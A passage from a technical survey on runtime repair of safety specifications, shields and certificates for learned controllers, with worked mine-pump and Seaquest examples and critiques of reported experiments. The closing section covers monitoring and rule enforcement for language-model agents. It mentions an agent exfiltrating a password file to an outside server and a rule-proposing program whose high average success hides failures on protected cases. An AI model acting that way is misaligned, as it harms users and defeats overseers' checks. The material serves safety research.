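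They also need new labels for the unsafe actions. SafeAdapt's labels are based only on the next step, so they would not forbid driving too fast towards a cliff until the last step before the edge. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a synthesized shield. An action would then count as unsafe if it takes the system out of the winning region, and a repaired shield would supply the labels for the new range.

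### Repairing a certificate from observed violations

Checking every state is impossible in many continuous systems. Engineers can instead train a second network, the certificate, together with the controller. For safety the certificate is usually a barrier function B, which gives each state a number and must meet three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
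- Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus B is at least 0. As B approaches 0, it can therefore fall only more and more slowly, and it never becomes negative.

If all three conditions hold everywhere, the system never reaches an unsafe state. Training encourages them to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so they must still be checked. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2025) deals with systems whose equations are unknown, which makes a complete check impossible.

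The monitor tests the conditions at each state it observes as the system runs. It estimates the rate of change from two successive readings, which is accurate if the readings are close together. A second version estimates how much time remains before a violation and warns if it is too short. A training program then adds the states from these warnings to its data and retrains both the controller and the certificate. The loop ends when the monitor finds no more violations.

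With a certificate, the monitor can detect a problem before any accident. It can also detect problems with stability, the property that the system eventually settles at its goal. No finite run can show that a system will never settle, but a stability certificate, called a Lyapunov function, must decrease at every moment until the system reaches the goal, and the monitor can detect immediately when it doesn't.

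An early warning may still come too late to prevent failure. The submarine's old invariant can serve as a barrier function if written as oxygen minus a quarter of the depth. When oxygen use doubles at depth 40 with 10 units left, this value becomes negative after one step of climbing. The monitor reports this four steps before the oxygen runs out, but the submarine is then nine steps from the surface.

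Yu and colleagues raised the measured safety rate of learned controllers in two control tasks this way. They say they cannot guarantee correctness without further assumptions about the dynamics. If the observed runs contain no violations, that is evidence that the repair worked, and more runs from more varied starting points strengthen it. It does not preserve an earlier proof, because both networks have changed.

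### Proving the certificate for the next few seconds

With a model of the dynamics, a monitor can prove properties of states the system has not reached yet. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate only for the region the system could enter soon, which saves a great deal of computation. For example, a grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has a trillion points, while a line along the system's path needs only about 100. The exact path isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to check a region around it, but that region is still a small part of the state space.

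At each observation, a program computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a certain time. A verifier then checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region. If the conditions might fail somewhere there, the monitor gives a warning and can start a fallback controller.

If the monitor makes an observation every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, the theorem requires each check to cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε seconds. For example, with ten observations per second and a fallback that needs 3 seconds, the monitor must check the next 3.2 seconds of operation in less than 0.1 seconds. As long as each check succeeds in time, the certificate's conditions hold for at least the next h seconds.

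This is a proof, but the monitor has to renew it continually. It covers only those seconds, and a fallback must be available when a check fails. It also depends on the model, as the train's proof did.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor does not need access to the controller, which makes it useful for systems that are updated often. Engineers can load new weights and keep the same monitor, as long as its calculations account for everything the new network might do.

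### Replacing a network again and again

Repeatedly replacing networks can make a system unstable, even if every network comes with its own stability proof. Suppose a system's state consists of two numbers (a, b), and the goal is (0, 0). One network turns (a, b) into (2b, 0) at each step, and the other turns it into (0, 2a). Either network alone reaches the goal within two steps from anywhere. But if engineers switch networks at every step, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, growing without limit.

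Control theory offers several conditions that rule this out for any number of replacements, provided the dynamics stay the same:

- **One Lyapunov function for all the networks.** If the same function falls under every network, it keeps falling through every replacement. Engineers can then switch at any moment.
- **A minimum wait.** Suppose each network has its own function, which shrinks by at least 10% per step, and that a replacement can at most quadruple the value, because the new function measures the same state differently. After 14 steps the old value has fallen to 23% of what it was, and four times that is still less than the original. A wait of at least 14 steps between replacements is therefore enough.
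- **A test of the current state.** Engineers can allow a replacement only when the new function's value is at most half of the value recorded at the previous replacement. After ten replacements, the recorded value is less than a thousandth of the first. All the functions must use a comparable scale, for example by never being smaller than the squared distance to the goal. Otherwise a new function could pass the test merely by using smaller numbers.

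In the example with two numbers, waiting two steps is enough, because the state has then reached the goal.

A certified range of weights could provide the first condition. If engineers proved that the same Lyapunov function decreases in every state for every network in the range, they could retrain within that range indefinitely. A statistical certificate would not be enough, because a function that decreases in 99% of states may increase in the states where the system gets stuck.

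### What stays fixed and what is proved

| Method | What must stay the same | What may change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAR | specification and dynamics | all weights, with a new verification each time | proof for the regions that pass the final verification, evidence from samples for the rest |
| Certified range for a classifier | old task and its distribution of examples | weights within the range, training data and algorithm | proof of average accuracy on the old task, at a chosen confidence level |
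| SafeAdapt | labels of unsafe actions | weights within the range, new task | proof that the most probable action is never one with an "unsafe" label |
| Certificate repair | safety or stability requirement | controller and certificate | evidence from observed runs |
| Runtime certificate check | certificate and model of the dynamics | controller, within what the check allows for | proof for the next few seconds |
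| Repeated replacement | dynamics, and one of the three conditions above | controller, any number of times | proof of stability |

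## Meeting liveness goals with a learned policy

An agent can be safe at every step and still never complete its task. A shield enforces safety by blocking individual actions, which works because every safety violation has a last moment when the system could still have avoided it. Liveness violations have no such moment. For example, if a submarine must eventually reach a diver, waiting one more step is always harmless, but waiting forever breaks the goal. The shield therefore can't identify a single action to block.

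Georgescu and colleagues state this limit in the second proposition of their 2025 paper. While the assumptions hold, their shield always leaves the agent a permitted action and enforces the safety guarantees. It keeps the recurring goals achievable but does not ensure that the agent achieves them.

### An agent that never dives

Suppose the Seaquest agent learns to stay at the surface. In the formal model its tank is always full, so it never leaves the winning region and the shield never intervenes. The agent never dives to a diver, even though it could at every step.

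This agent would score perfectly on the paper's measure of success, because Georgescu and colleagues count only whether the oxygen runs out. They leave out the diver goals because the shield cannot enforce them. Two agents trained with constrained optimization instead of a shield came fairly close to this behaviour. They never ran out of oxygen after the fast rate began, but earned only 20 and 22 points, compared with 59 for the agent with the adaptive shield.

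In the mine, the safety rules happen to do the work, because they force the pump on whatever the agent prefers.

Random exploration is a poor substitute for enforcement. Suppose an agent dives with probability 1% at each step and otherwise climbs, or stays put if it is at the surface. It will eventually reach the nearest diver, at depth 24, with probability 1, but this takes almost a trillion steps on average, or about 30,000 years at one step per second.

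### A shield that pushes towards the goal

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that enforces liveness as well as safety. Synthesis marks the actions the agent must never take, those it may take only finitely often, and groups of actions that make progress. If the system keeps returning to states where a progress group is available, the agent must keep taking actions from that group.

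The shield counts how often the agent has skipped each group since last using it. It multiplies the count by a parameter γ, adds the result to the probability of the progress actions, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold. If the agent would choose the progress action 10% of the time and one other action 90% of the time, the probability of progress after n skips is

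```
(0.1 + γn) / (1 + γn)
```

With γ = 0.1, this reaches 55% after 10 skips. With a threshold of 5%, the shield removes the other action after 170 skips, so the agent has to make progress. With γ = 1, the shield removes it after 17 skips.

Anand and colleagues prove that a run starting in the winning region then meets the specification with certainty if synthesis treats chance events as an opponent's moves, and with probability 1 otherwise. The method requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities.

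In 383 random grid worlds, a robot trained only to collect rewards also had to keep visiting a certain region. Raising γ made the visits more frequent but lowered the reward, most steeply when the region was far from the rewards. Operators can change γ during the run, for instance to send a robot to its charging station when the battery is low.

### Taking over after a deadline

Engineers can also give the agent a fixed time to reach its next goal and let a synthesized controller take over if it fails. Since the shield has kept the system in the winning region, the controller has a winning strategy from wherever the agent left off. The controller reaches the goal and hands control back to the agent.

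In Seaquest at the fast oxygen rate, the controller needs at most 21 steps to reach depth 44, plus any time spent refilling. The worst case is a submarine at depth 40 with too little oxygen to go deeper. It must climb for 10 steps and then dive for 11. If the agent has 500 steps before each takeover, the controller is in charge at most about 4% of the time. There is no such limit if the strategy has to wait for the environment, as the pump must wait for methane to clear.

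Leaving the synthesized controller in charge permanently lowers the reward. In the mine, Georgescu and colleagues measured an average reward of −1,018 for the controller synthesized from the repaired specification and −765 for the agent with the adaptive shield. Both obeyed the repaired rules in every evaluation episode.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a controller for systems with continuous states together with a certificate, such as a ranking function, that proves the controller reaches its goal. Checking the certificate requires a model of the system.

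### Goals with a deadline

If the specification contains the deadline, the goal becomes a safety property and an ordinary shield can enforce it. Suppose the submarine must reach depth 44 at least once every 100 steps. An agent at the surface with a full tank may take any action until 11 steps remain, and then the shield permits only diving.

The shield has to track the time left, which multiplies the number of states by about 100. The submarine's 1,495 combinations of depth and oxygen become about 150,000 states, which is still manageable. The deadline also has to be achievable. At the fast rate, a deadline of 20 steps would make the specification unrealizable, because a submarine that leaves depth 44 to refill needs at least 22 steps to get back.

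Where the goal depends on a recurring event in the environment, such as methane clearing, that event needs a deadline too.

### Rewards derived from the formula

Another approach is to train the agent on rewards computed from the temporal formula. These rewards are usually discounted, so that later ones count for less, which can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one route has a 60% chance of reaching the goal in 10 steps and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the risky route is worth 0.54 and the certain one 0.37. With a factor of 0.999, they are worth 0.59 and 0.90. Choosing a suitable factor therefore requires knowing the environment.

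Average reward per step avoids discounting, but it can fail to distinguish a policy that meets a goal from one that doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car can behave exactly like one that never goes, so the two have the same long-run average if the reward depends only on the current step.

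The paper proves that rewards with a finite memory solve this problem, because any policy that maximizes their long-run average also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Its algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. With probability 1, every policy it produces from some round onwards is optimal, but nobody can tell when that round has come.

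### What a fixed number of samples cannot teach

This uncertainty is unavoidable for a learner that knows nothing about the environment's probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove it in a standard framework called PAC, for "probably approximately correct":

- The environment is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities the learner does not know.
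- The learner observes N transitions and then outputs a policy.
- The policy is good enough if its probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible.
- The learner must output a good enough policy with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment. N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

They prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed N, the first N steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. Neither "eventually reach the goal" nor "always avoid the trap" is finitary.

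The proof uses two nearly identical environments. Each has a starting state, a goal and a trap, and the agent has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to the trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the actions are swapped. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, so the learner only has to find out which action that is.

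Until it sees a transition out of the starting state, the learner has no evidence either way. The probability of seeing none in N attempts is (1 − p)^N. In that case no policy can be nearly optimal in both environments, because its chances of success in the two add up to 1. In at least one of them, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping this at or below δ requires

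```
N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)
```

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the minimum is:

| Probability p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

All these environments have three states and two actions, so any sample size based on those numbers is the same for all of them, and it is too small when p is small enough. With a million samples and p = 10⁻⁷, the learner still fails at least 45% of the time in one of the two environments. The proof extends to every other formula that is not finitary. In tests of existing algorithms, Yang and colleagues also found that the number of samples needed for 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell.

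The theorem covers both safety and liveness, but it does not apply to a shield's safety rules, because these come from a model instead of from samples. The model specifies which transitions are possible, however rare. An engineer who leaves liveness to the learner loses this advantage for liveness, while the shield of Anand and colleagues keeps it.

### Ways around the theorem

Goals with a deadline are finitary, so they are learnable. In the example with p = 0.000001, the best policy has about a 0.01% probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps, so a learner that picks the wrong action is still within 0.01 percentage points of the optimum. A "nearly optimal" policy can therefore be of little use when the deadline is much shorter than the time usually needed to reach the goal.

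Knowledge of the environment also helps. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) give the learner a recurrence time T, the number of steps within which a run very probably settles into a set of states it never leaves and visits each of them twice. Their algorithm assumes that any action it has not tested enough leads to success, which makes the agent try it. The algorithm stops when its current policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

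The polynomial can still be large. In a small grid world with 12 states, 4 actions and T = 19, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a policy within 30 percentage points of the optimum. The run took about 40 minutes, and every policy Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal, so the formula is probably far too cautious.

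Engineers who don't know T can bound it using the smallest transition probability, but the bound is very loose. For this grid world it comes to about 22 billion steps instead of 19. After a repair, they also need a value that holds for the changed environment, and samples from before the change may be misleading.

The remaining option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that an objective is learnable if, for any desired precision, some finite number of initial steps determines the score to within that precision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps determine the total discounted reward to within 1% of its maximum. "Eventually" does not meet this condition, because two runs can be identical for a million steps before one reaches the goal and the other never does. A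 version of temporal logic in which each "eventually" has a randomly drawn deadline does meet it. The learner's guarantee then applies to the new objective, and as the two routes showed, the best policy for a discounted objective may be bad for the original goal.

### Goals postponed by repeated repairs

Even a controller that enforces liveness may never reach its goal if repairs keep interrupting it. Suppose the submarine needs 11 dives to reach the diver at depth 44, but an alarm goes off after every 10. Each time, the fallback brings the submarine to the surface and a new controller takes over. The submarine never reaches the diver, even though each controller would get it there if allowed to keep running.

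A liveness proof covers a controller that runs forever, so it does not apply to any controller in an endless series of replacements. Safety proofs still apply, because each one covers every finite stretch of its controller's run, and the whole run stays safe as long as each handover happens inside the new controller's winning region. Passing unmet obligations to the next controller is not enough for liveness, because the same request can remain pending through every handover.

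The system must also keep making progress despite the repairs. A ranking function can measure progress, for example by counting the dives the submarine still needs. The count falls from 11 to 1 before the alarm, and surfacing raises it back to 11. If each repair raised the count by less than the controller had lowered it since the previous repair, the submarine would eventually arrive.

The new controller also needs the old one's memory. A GR(1) controller works through its goals in a cycle, and if every replacement starts with the first goal, the system may never get to the second. If the shield of Anand and colleagues is replaced, the new shield should take over the old one's counts of skipped actions. Their method lets operators add goals during a run, but only while the system is in the combined winning region of the old and new goals.

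### When the repairs must stop

If only finitely many repairs occur, the last controller runs forever, and its liveness proof applies from then on. The repairs must eventually stop if the repair program can choose from only finitely many different assumptions and each repair makes the assumptions strictly weaker, because the same assumptions can then never recur.

The soundness theorem of Georgescu and colleagues supplies the second condition whenever a run really has broken an assumption.

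For the mine, the bound is 20 repairs, provided that every repair keeps the form of the original step rules. These rules use the three current values and the previous pump setting, which have 16 combinations, and restrict the next two readings, which have 4. The original assumptions exclude 20 of the resulting 64 cases, and each repair permits at least one more of those 20.

The argument fails if a program can keep generating weaker formulas, for example by doubling a time limit from 50 steps to 100, 200 and so on. It also fails if false alarms trigger repairs that leave the assumptions unchanged. Even when the chain must end, usually nobody can tell which repair was the last, so there is no limit on how long the system may take to reach the goal.

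At the end of the longest possible chain, the assumptions permit everything, so only guarantees that need no assumptions remain. In the mine, the two repaired pump rules remain, but the guarantee that high water eventually clears is lost. Other systems may have no guarantees left. Georgescu and colleagues say their search accepts an empty guarantee only when all less drastic repairs have failed.

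Weakened guarantees also stay weakened after a disturbance passes. If oxygen use in Seaquest returns to normal, the submarine's goals of reaching divers at depths 68 and 92 remain deleted.

A more careful repair could have kept one of these goals in a weaker form:

```
GF( fast_rate ∨ depth = 68 )
```

If the fast rate eventually stops for good, this formula again requires the submarine to keep visiting depth 68. The submarine can do so safely even if the fast rate might return at any moment, because a dive at the normal rate leaves 47 units of a full tank and surfacing at the fast rate uses 34. The same change would not work for depth 92, where 41 units would be left and the submarine might need 46. Engineers can restore the depth 92 goal only if they also restore the assumption that oxygen use stays normal.

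Restoring assumptions invalidates the argument that repairs must stop, since the system could alternate forever between the original specification and a weakened one. To keep this from blocking the goals that both specifications share, the program may restore the original only after the system has reached each shared goal at least once since the previous restoration. If there are infinitely many restorations, the system therefore reaches those goals infinitely often. If there are finitely many, the chain of weakenings after the last one must end, and the final controller pursues the goals for as long as its assumptions hold.

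## Testing a repaired system

A proof about a repair covers a model, and the software may contain mistakes that the proof does not cover, so the complete loop from alarm to new shield also needs testing. Georgescu and colleagues ran this loop in simulations of the mine pump and Seaquest. In both, they trained the agents in environments where every assumption held, then evaluated them in environments where one assumption failed.

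### The mine pump

The agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns to estimate the value of each action. It trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where methane and high water never occurred together, although they could during evaluation. The experiment used ten runs with different random seeds, each evaluated over 20 episodes.

An episode counted as a success only if the pump obeyed both repaired rules throughout. The pump had to be on after high water when there was no methane, and off after methane.

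| Agent or controller | Reward | Successful episodes | Steps on which the shield overrode the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% | – |
| Agent, high-water rule enforced | −669 | 0% | 1% |
| Agent, methane rule enforced | −814 | 0% | 40% |
| Agent, both original rules enforced where possible | −747 | 0% | 40% |
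| Agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |

(The paper's description of the two single-rule shields has them the other way round. The table follows their measured behaviour.)

The rewards are negative because they are sums of penalties for electricity use, pump switching, and high water, which loses one point per step. Pumping in methane adds no penalty, so the shield that scored −747 lost no points for the steps on which it might have caused an explosion in the mine. Its 18-point lead over the adaptive shield is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. The adaptive shield's 253-point lead over the repaired controller is much larger, and both of them satisfied the rules.

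Judging by the override rates, the networks seem to have learned less than one would infer from the success rates. With the simulation's switching probabilities, methane is present 40% of the time in the long run, so a 40% override rate is what one would expect if the agent tried to pump at nearly every step with methane. Even with the adaptive shield, the rate was 19%. Anyone who later removed the shield could not rely on the network to keep the pump off when methane is present.

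A simpler shield would have passed the same test. When the two original rules conflicted, the shield that scored −747 let the agent's action through. If engineers had programmed it to switch the pump off in those states, it would have satisfied the repaired rules exactly, with no monitor, learner or new synthesis. Pranger and Könighofer's software already has a default of this kind, which permits the least risky actions when none meets the risk limit. The mine pump experiment shows that the repair loop works, but a fair test of its value would compare it with this simpler shield.

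### Seaquest

The Seaquest agents learned from screen images by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small updates. They trained for 10 million steps with each of five seeds, and each run ended with 20 evaluation episodes. Oxygen fell by one unit per step in training, eight times as fast as in the original game. In evaluation, it fell by two units per step once 48 units were left.

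| Shield | Reward during training | Reward in evaluation | Evaluation episodes without running out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Considers oxygen but not depth | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Built for the normal rate | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Built in advance for the fast rate | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| Adaptive | 225 | 59 | 100% |

All four shields kept the submarine from running out of oxygen during training, while the unshielded agent avoided running out in only 19% of episodes. In the evaluation, results differed between the shields that accounted for the fast rate and those that didn't.

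The shield built in advance scored 17 points higher than the adaptive one, but the standard error of the difference is about 25, so it is unclear which earns more. An engineer who can foresee the fault doesn't need to repair the system while it runs. The adaptive shield is useful when nobody foresaw the fault, but that case was not tested in Seaquest, as can be seen in the repair log.

The new shield restored oxygen safety, but the adaptive agent's reward fell from 225 in training to 59 in evaluation. Georgescu and colleagues give two possible reasons: the fast rate leaves less time to collect points, and the agents may have memorized routes through a deterministic game. They suggest that retraining may be necessary to recover the reward.

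### What the success rates measured

No agent could have met the mine's original guarantees when methane and high water coincided, so scoring against the repaired ones was reasonable. But this scoring made the result depend on which guarantee the repair weakened. If the repair had weakened the methane rule instead, the adaptive shield in the table would have failed, and the controller from the original specification would probably have scored 100%, since it always pumped after high water.

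The scoring also tested the formulas that the adaptive shield enforces. A perfect score is good evidence that the software implements the repaired rules correctly, but it can't show that they were the right rules. If the 200 mine episodes were independent, observing no failures would put the true failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. For the 100 Seaquest episodes, the bound would be about 3%, but episodes of a deterministic game may be too similar to count as independent.

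Readers also need to check whether a percentage counts time steps or episodes, because the episode rate is the useful one when a single failure is enough to cause an accident. In the mine, the original controller scores 96% on the methane rule in one table and has a success rate of 0% in another. These figures can both be right only if the first counts steps and the second counts whole episodes. The Seaquest agent with the old shield had oxygen 98% of the time but ran out in every episode.

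A worse agent can score higher even when safe steps are counted correctly. The unshielded submarine spent 83% of its evaluation time in the winning region, compared with 71% for the one with the old shield. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the unshielded agent was less competent, so an enemy often hit it before its oxygen became a problem.

Seaquest's success rate leaves out the diver goals. Adding the repaired goals to the score would have only partly fixed this, because the repair deleted two of the four. An agent could ignore every diver at the two greatest depths and still meet all the remaining goals.

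### What the logged repair changed

Georgescu and colleagues print the log of one Seaquest repair. In condensed form, it reads:

```
Broken assumption:    G( oxygen = 49 → X ¬faster_rate )
Current state:        oxygen = 48, depth = 35, faster_rate = true
Assumption removed:   G( oxygen = 49 → X ¬faster_rate )
Synthesis check:      unrealizable
Guarantees removed:   GF rescues3,  GF rescues4
Synthesis check:      realizable
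```

The main text of the paper describes a different repair, in which the program weakens the original assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step to "one or two units". This would mean that the program had learned the new rate from what it observed. But according to the log, it only deleted formulas.

Deletion was enough because the specification already described the fault. Its designers had included the variable `faster_rate`, a rule that oxygen falls by two units per step when this variable is true, and another that the fast rate never ends. They had then forbidden the variable from becoming true, with a separate rule for each oxygen level. The repair deleted one of these last rules, and the rules for the fast rate took effect.

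A fault the designers had not anticipated would be much harder to repair. The specification stores oxygen as a binary number, so a program that had to discover a loss of two units would need new rules relating the bits before and after each step. The experiment does not show whether the learner could find those rules.

The printed rules also can't be exactly the ones the software used. Once the fast rate has begun at 48 units, one rule requires it to continue, while the ban for level 48 requires it to be off at the next step. The environment then has no legal move, which counts as a win for the system, so the synthesis tool would not have needed to delete any rescue goals. The ban was probably meant only to stop the fast rate from starting. The code is public, so a reviewer can check which version it uses.

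### Whether the world waited

This kind of simulator advances only when the software triggers the next step, so no water flowed in and the submarine used no oxygen while the agent paused for a repair. Georgescu and colleagues describe the repair time as reasonable for deployment, but they measured reward, success and overrides, not how long repairs took.

Corsi and Mallik report times for a narrower problem in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. Their robot navigates unknown territory, and its safety specification changes whenever it discovers an obstacle. Preparing the shield before deployment took a few minutes. Adapting it at each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, while recomputing it from scratch was up to five times slower. Engineers know in advance that obstacles may appear, so the program only has to fill in where they are.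 A program that must also search for new formulas has more to do in the same time.

### Tests for a reviewer to request

These gaps suggest several further experiments, most of which need only small changes to the existing simulations:

1. Use a fault that is missing from the specification. In Seaquest, one group could write the specification and another could choose the fault without seeing it, such as an oxygen loss of three units per step. In the mine, the pump could weaken until it removes only one unit per step, less than the heaviest inflow. A correct repair would then have to give up any guarantee that relies on pumping to clear the water.

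2. Start the fault near the edge of the winning region. The published test began it at 48 units of oxygen, where every depth is still recoverable. A fuller test would begin it in each of the 1,219 underwater states that the old invariant admits. The right result is not 100%: a correct system saves the submarine from 943 of these states and reports the other 276 as beyond any guarantee. Rounding matters here as well. The model uses depths in multiples of four, but the log records a depth of 35. If the software rounded this down to 32, the shield would reserve oxygen for eight steps to the surface when the submarine needs nine.

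3. Keep the simulation running during the repair. The authors should say which controller acts in the meantime and report the longest delay from the violation to the switch, as well as the average. In the mine, the water can rise from the mark to its maximum in four steps, so an average of three could hide some floods.

4. Cause several violations in one run. The fast rate could begin at 48 units on one dive and at 30 on the next, then disappear. Since the specification has a separate ban for each oxygen level, the second dive should trigger a second repair. The test should record how many guarantees remain after each one and whether the submarine still reaches its goals. Meng and colleagues distinguish temporary violations from long-lasting ones, and a good test would include both.

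5. Score every run against the original guarantees too. For the mine, this means counting the steps on which each pump rule fails and separating those where methane and high water made a failure unavoidable. For Seaquest, it means counting rescues at each of the four depths and the longest wait for each. Deleted goals should stay in the table, so that a reader can see what the repair cost.

### Evidence beyond the two simulations

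Zudaire and colleagues tested the handover on a real quadcopter in flight, but they did not test automatic repair, because no program had to work out which assumption was false.

In *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables*, Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues (2026) tested seven variants of their method on six real-world case studies with 12 requirements in total, and found that it produced correct and useful repairs. This supports the claim that software can repair realistic requirements, but they didn't test whether a running machine can safely adopt the repaired requirements.

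According to Pranger and Könighofer, even ordinary shielding has seen limited use in reinforcement learning. They blame a lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to build models. Their demonstrations use grid worlds.

Temporal rules have also become common for agents built on language models, which can run code or operate other software. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying such agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which restricts what the model can generate so that its actions obey the rules, and reports 100% conformance on multiple benchmarks. *VIGIL* (2026) checks rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as a rule that the agent must meet an obligation before releasing a file. Because the recorded run is finite, a solver can decide whether the run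 breaks such a rule.

Both systems enforce temporal rules. Georgescu and colleagues repaired such rules for the mine pump while it was running, but there still seems to be no such experiment with a language-model agent. The closest work is *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which revises an agent's safety rules between runs. People label past runs as safe or unsafe, and a program uses ILASP, the same logic learner as in the mine pump repair, to look for rules that classify them better.

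The test data consisted of 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed dangers, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Task | Rules | False alarms | Missed dangers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | written by experts | 31 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Running code | revised | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Household robot | written by experts | 0 | 35 | 0.49 |
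| Household robot | revised | 4 | 3 | 0.93 |

The household result may be too favourable. Ma and colleagues say they tested the revised rules on separate data, but the reported counts include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. The score therefore seems to include runs that the program used to revise the rules.

The rules also check only one event at a time. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a password file and then contacts an outside server. Each action may be harmless alone, so forbidding the sequence requires a rule that takes earlier events into account. A revised rule here also only has to score better on the labelled runs, whereas the mine pump repair keeps a formal guarantee.

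*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) covers temporal rules that change during operation. Each rule requires a response within a certain time, with at least a certain probability. For example, hospital staff must respond to an alarm about a patient's low blood oxygen. An AI program may propose a new rule, but a separate program, the governor, decides whether to adopt it. The governor keeps the parts that engineers have marked as protected and tests each proposal on cases that arise after the proposal. The experiments use synthetic data and no language-model agent.

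Lanotte's main warning is that a high average can hide failures in protected cases. Suppose 5% of alarms are protected, and under a proposed rule the staff respond in time to every alarm except these. The overall success rate is 95%, so the rule passes a 90% requirement despite failing every protected case. In the experiments, this kind of failure arose without a deliberate attack, because the proposing program ranked rules by their overall success. The governor therefore has to test the protected cases separately.

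When a rule changes, any duty still open is judged by the version of the rule that created it. If staff had five minutes to respond when an alarm sounded, a response after seven minutes is a failure, even if a new rule has since extended the limit to eight. Otherwise, a system could hide failures by changing the rules before the failures were counted.

Testing protected cases separately takes a lot of data. If the measured success rate is 95%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 920 cases to show with 99% confidence that the true rate is above 90%. If only one alarm in 20 is protected, the governor needs about 18,400 alarms to collect those cases, which takes nearly 13 days at one alarm per minute. Repeated decisions require still more data. The delay may be acceptable when a hospital's routines drift over several months, but a submarine that is losing oxygen twice as fast as expected needs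 a new rule within a few steps.
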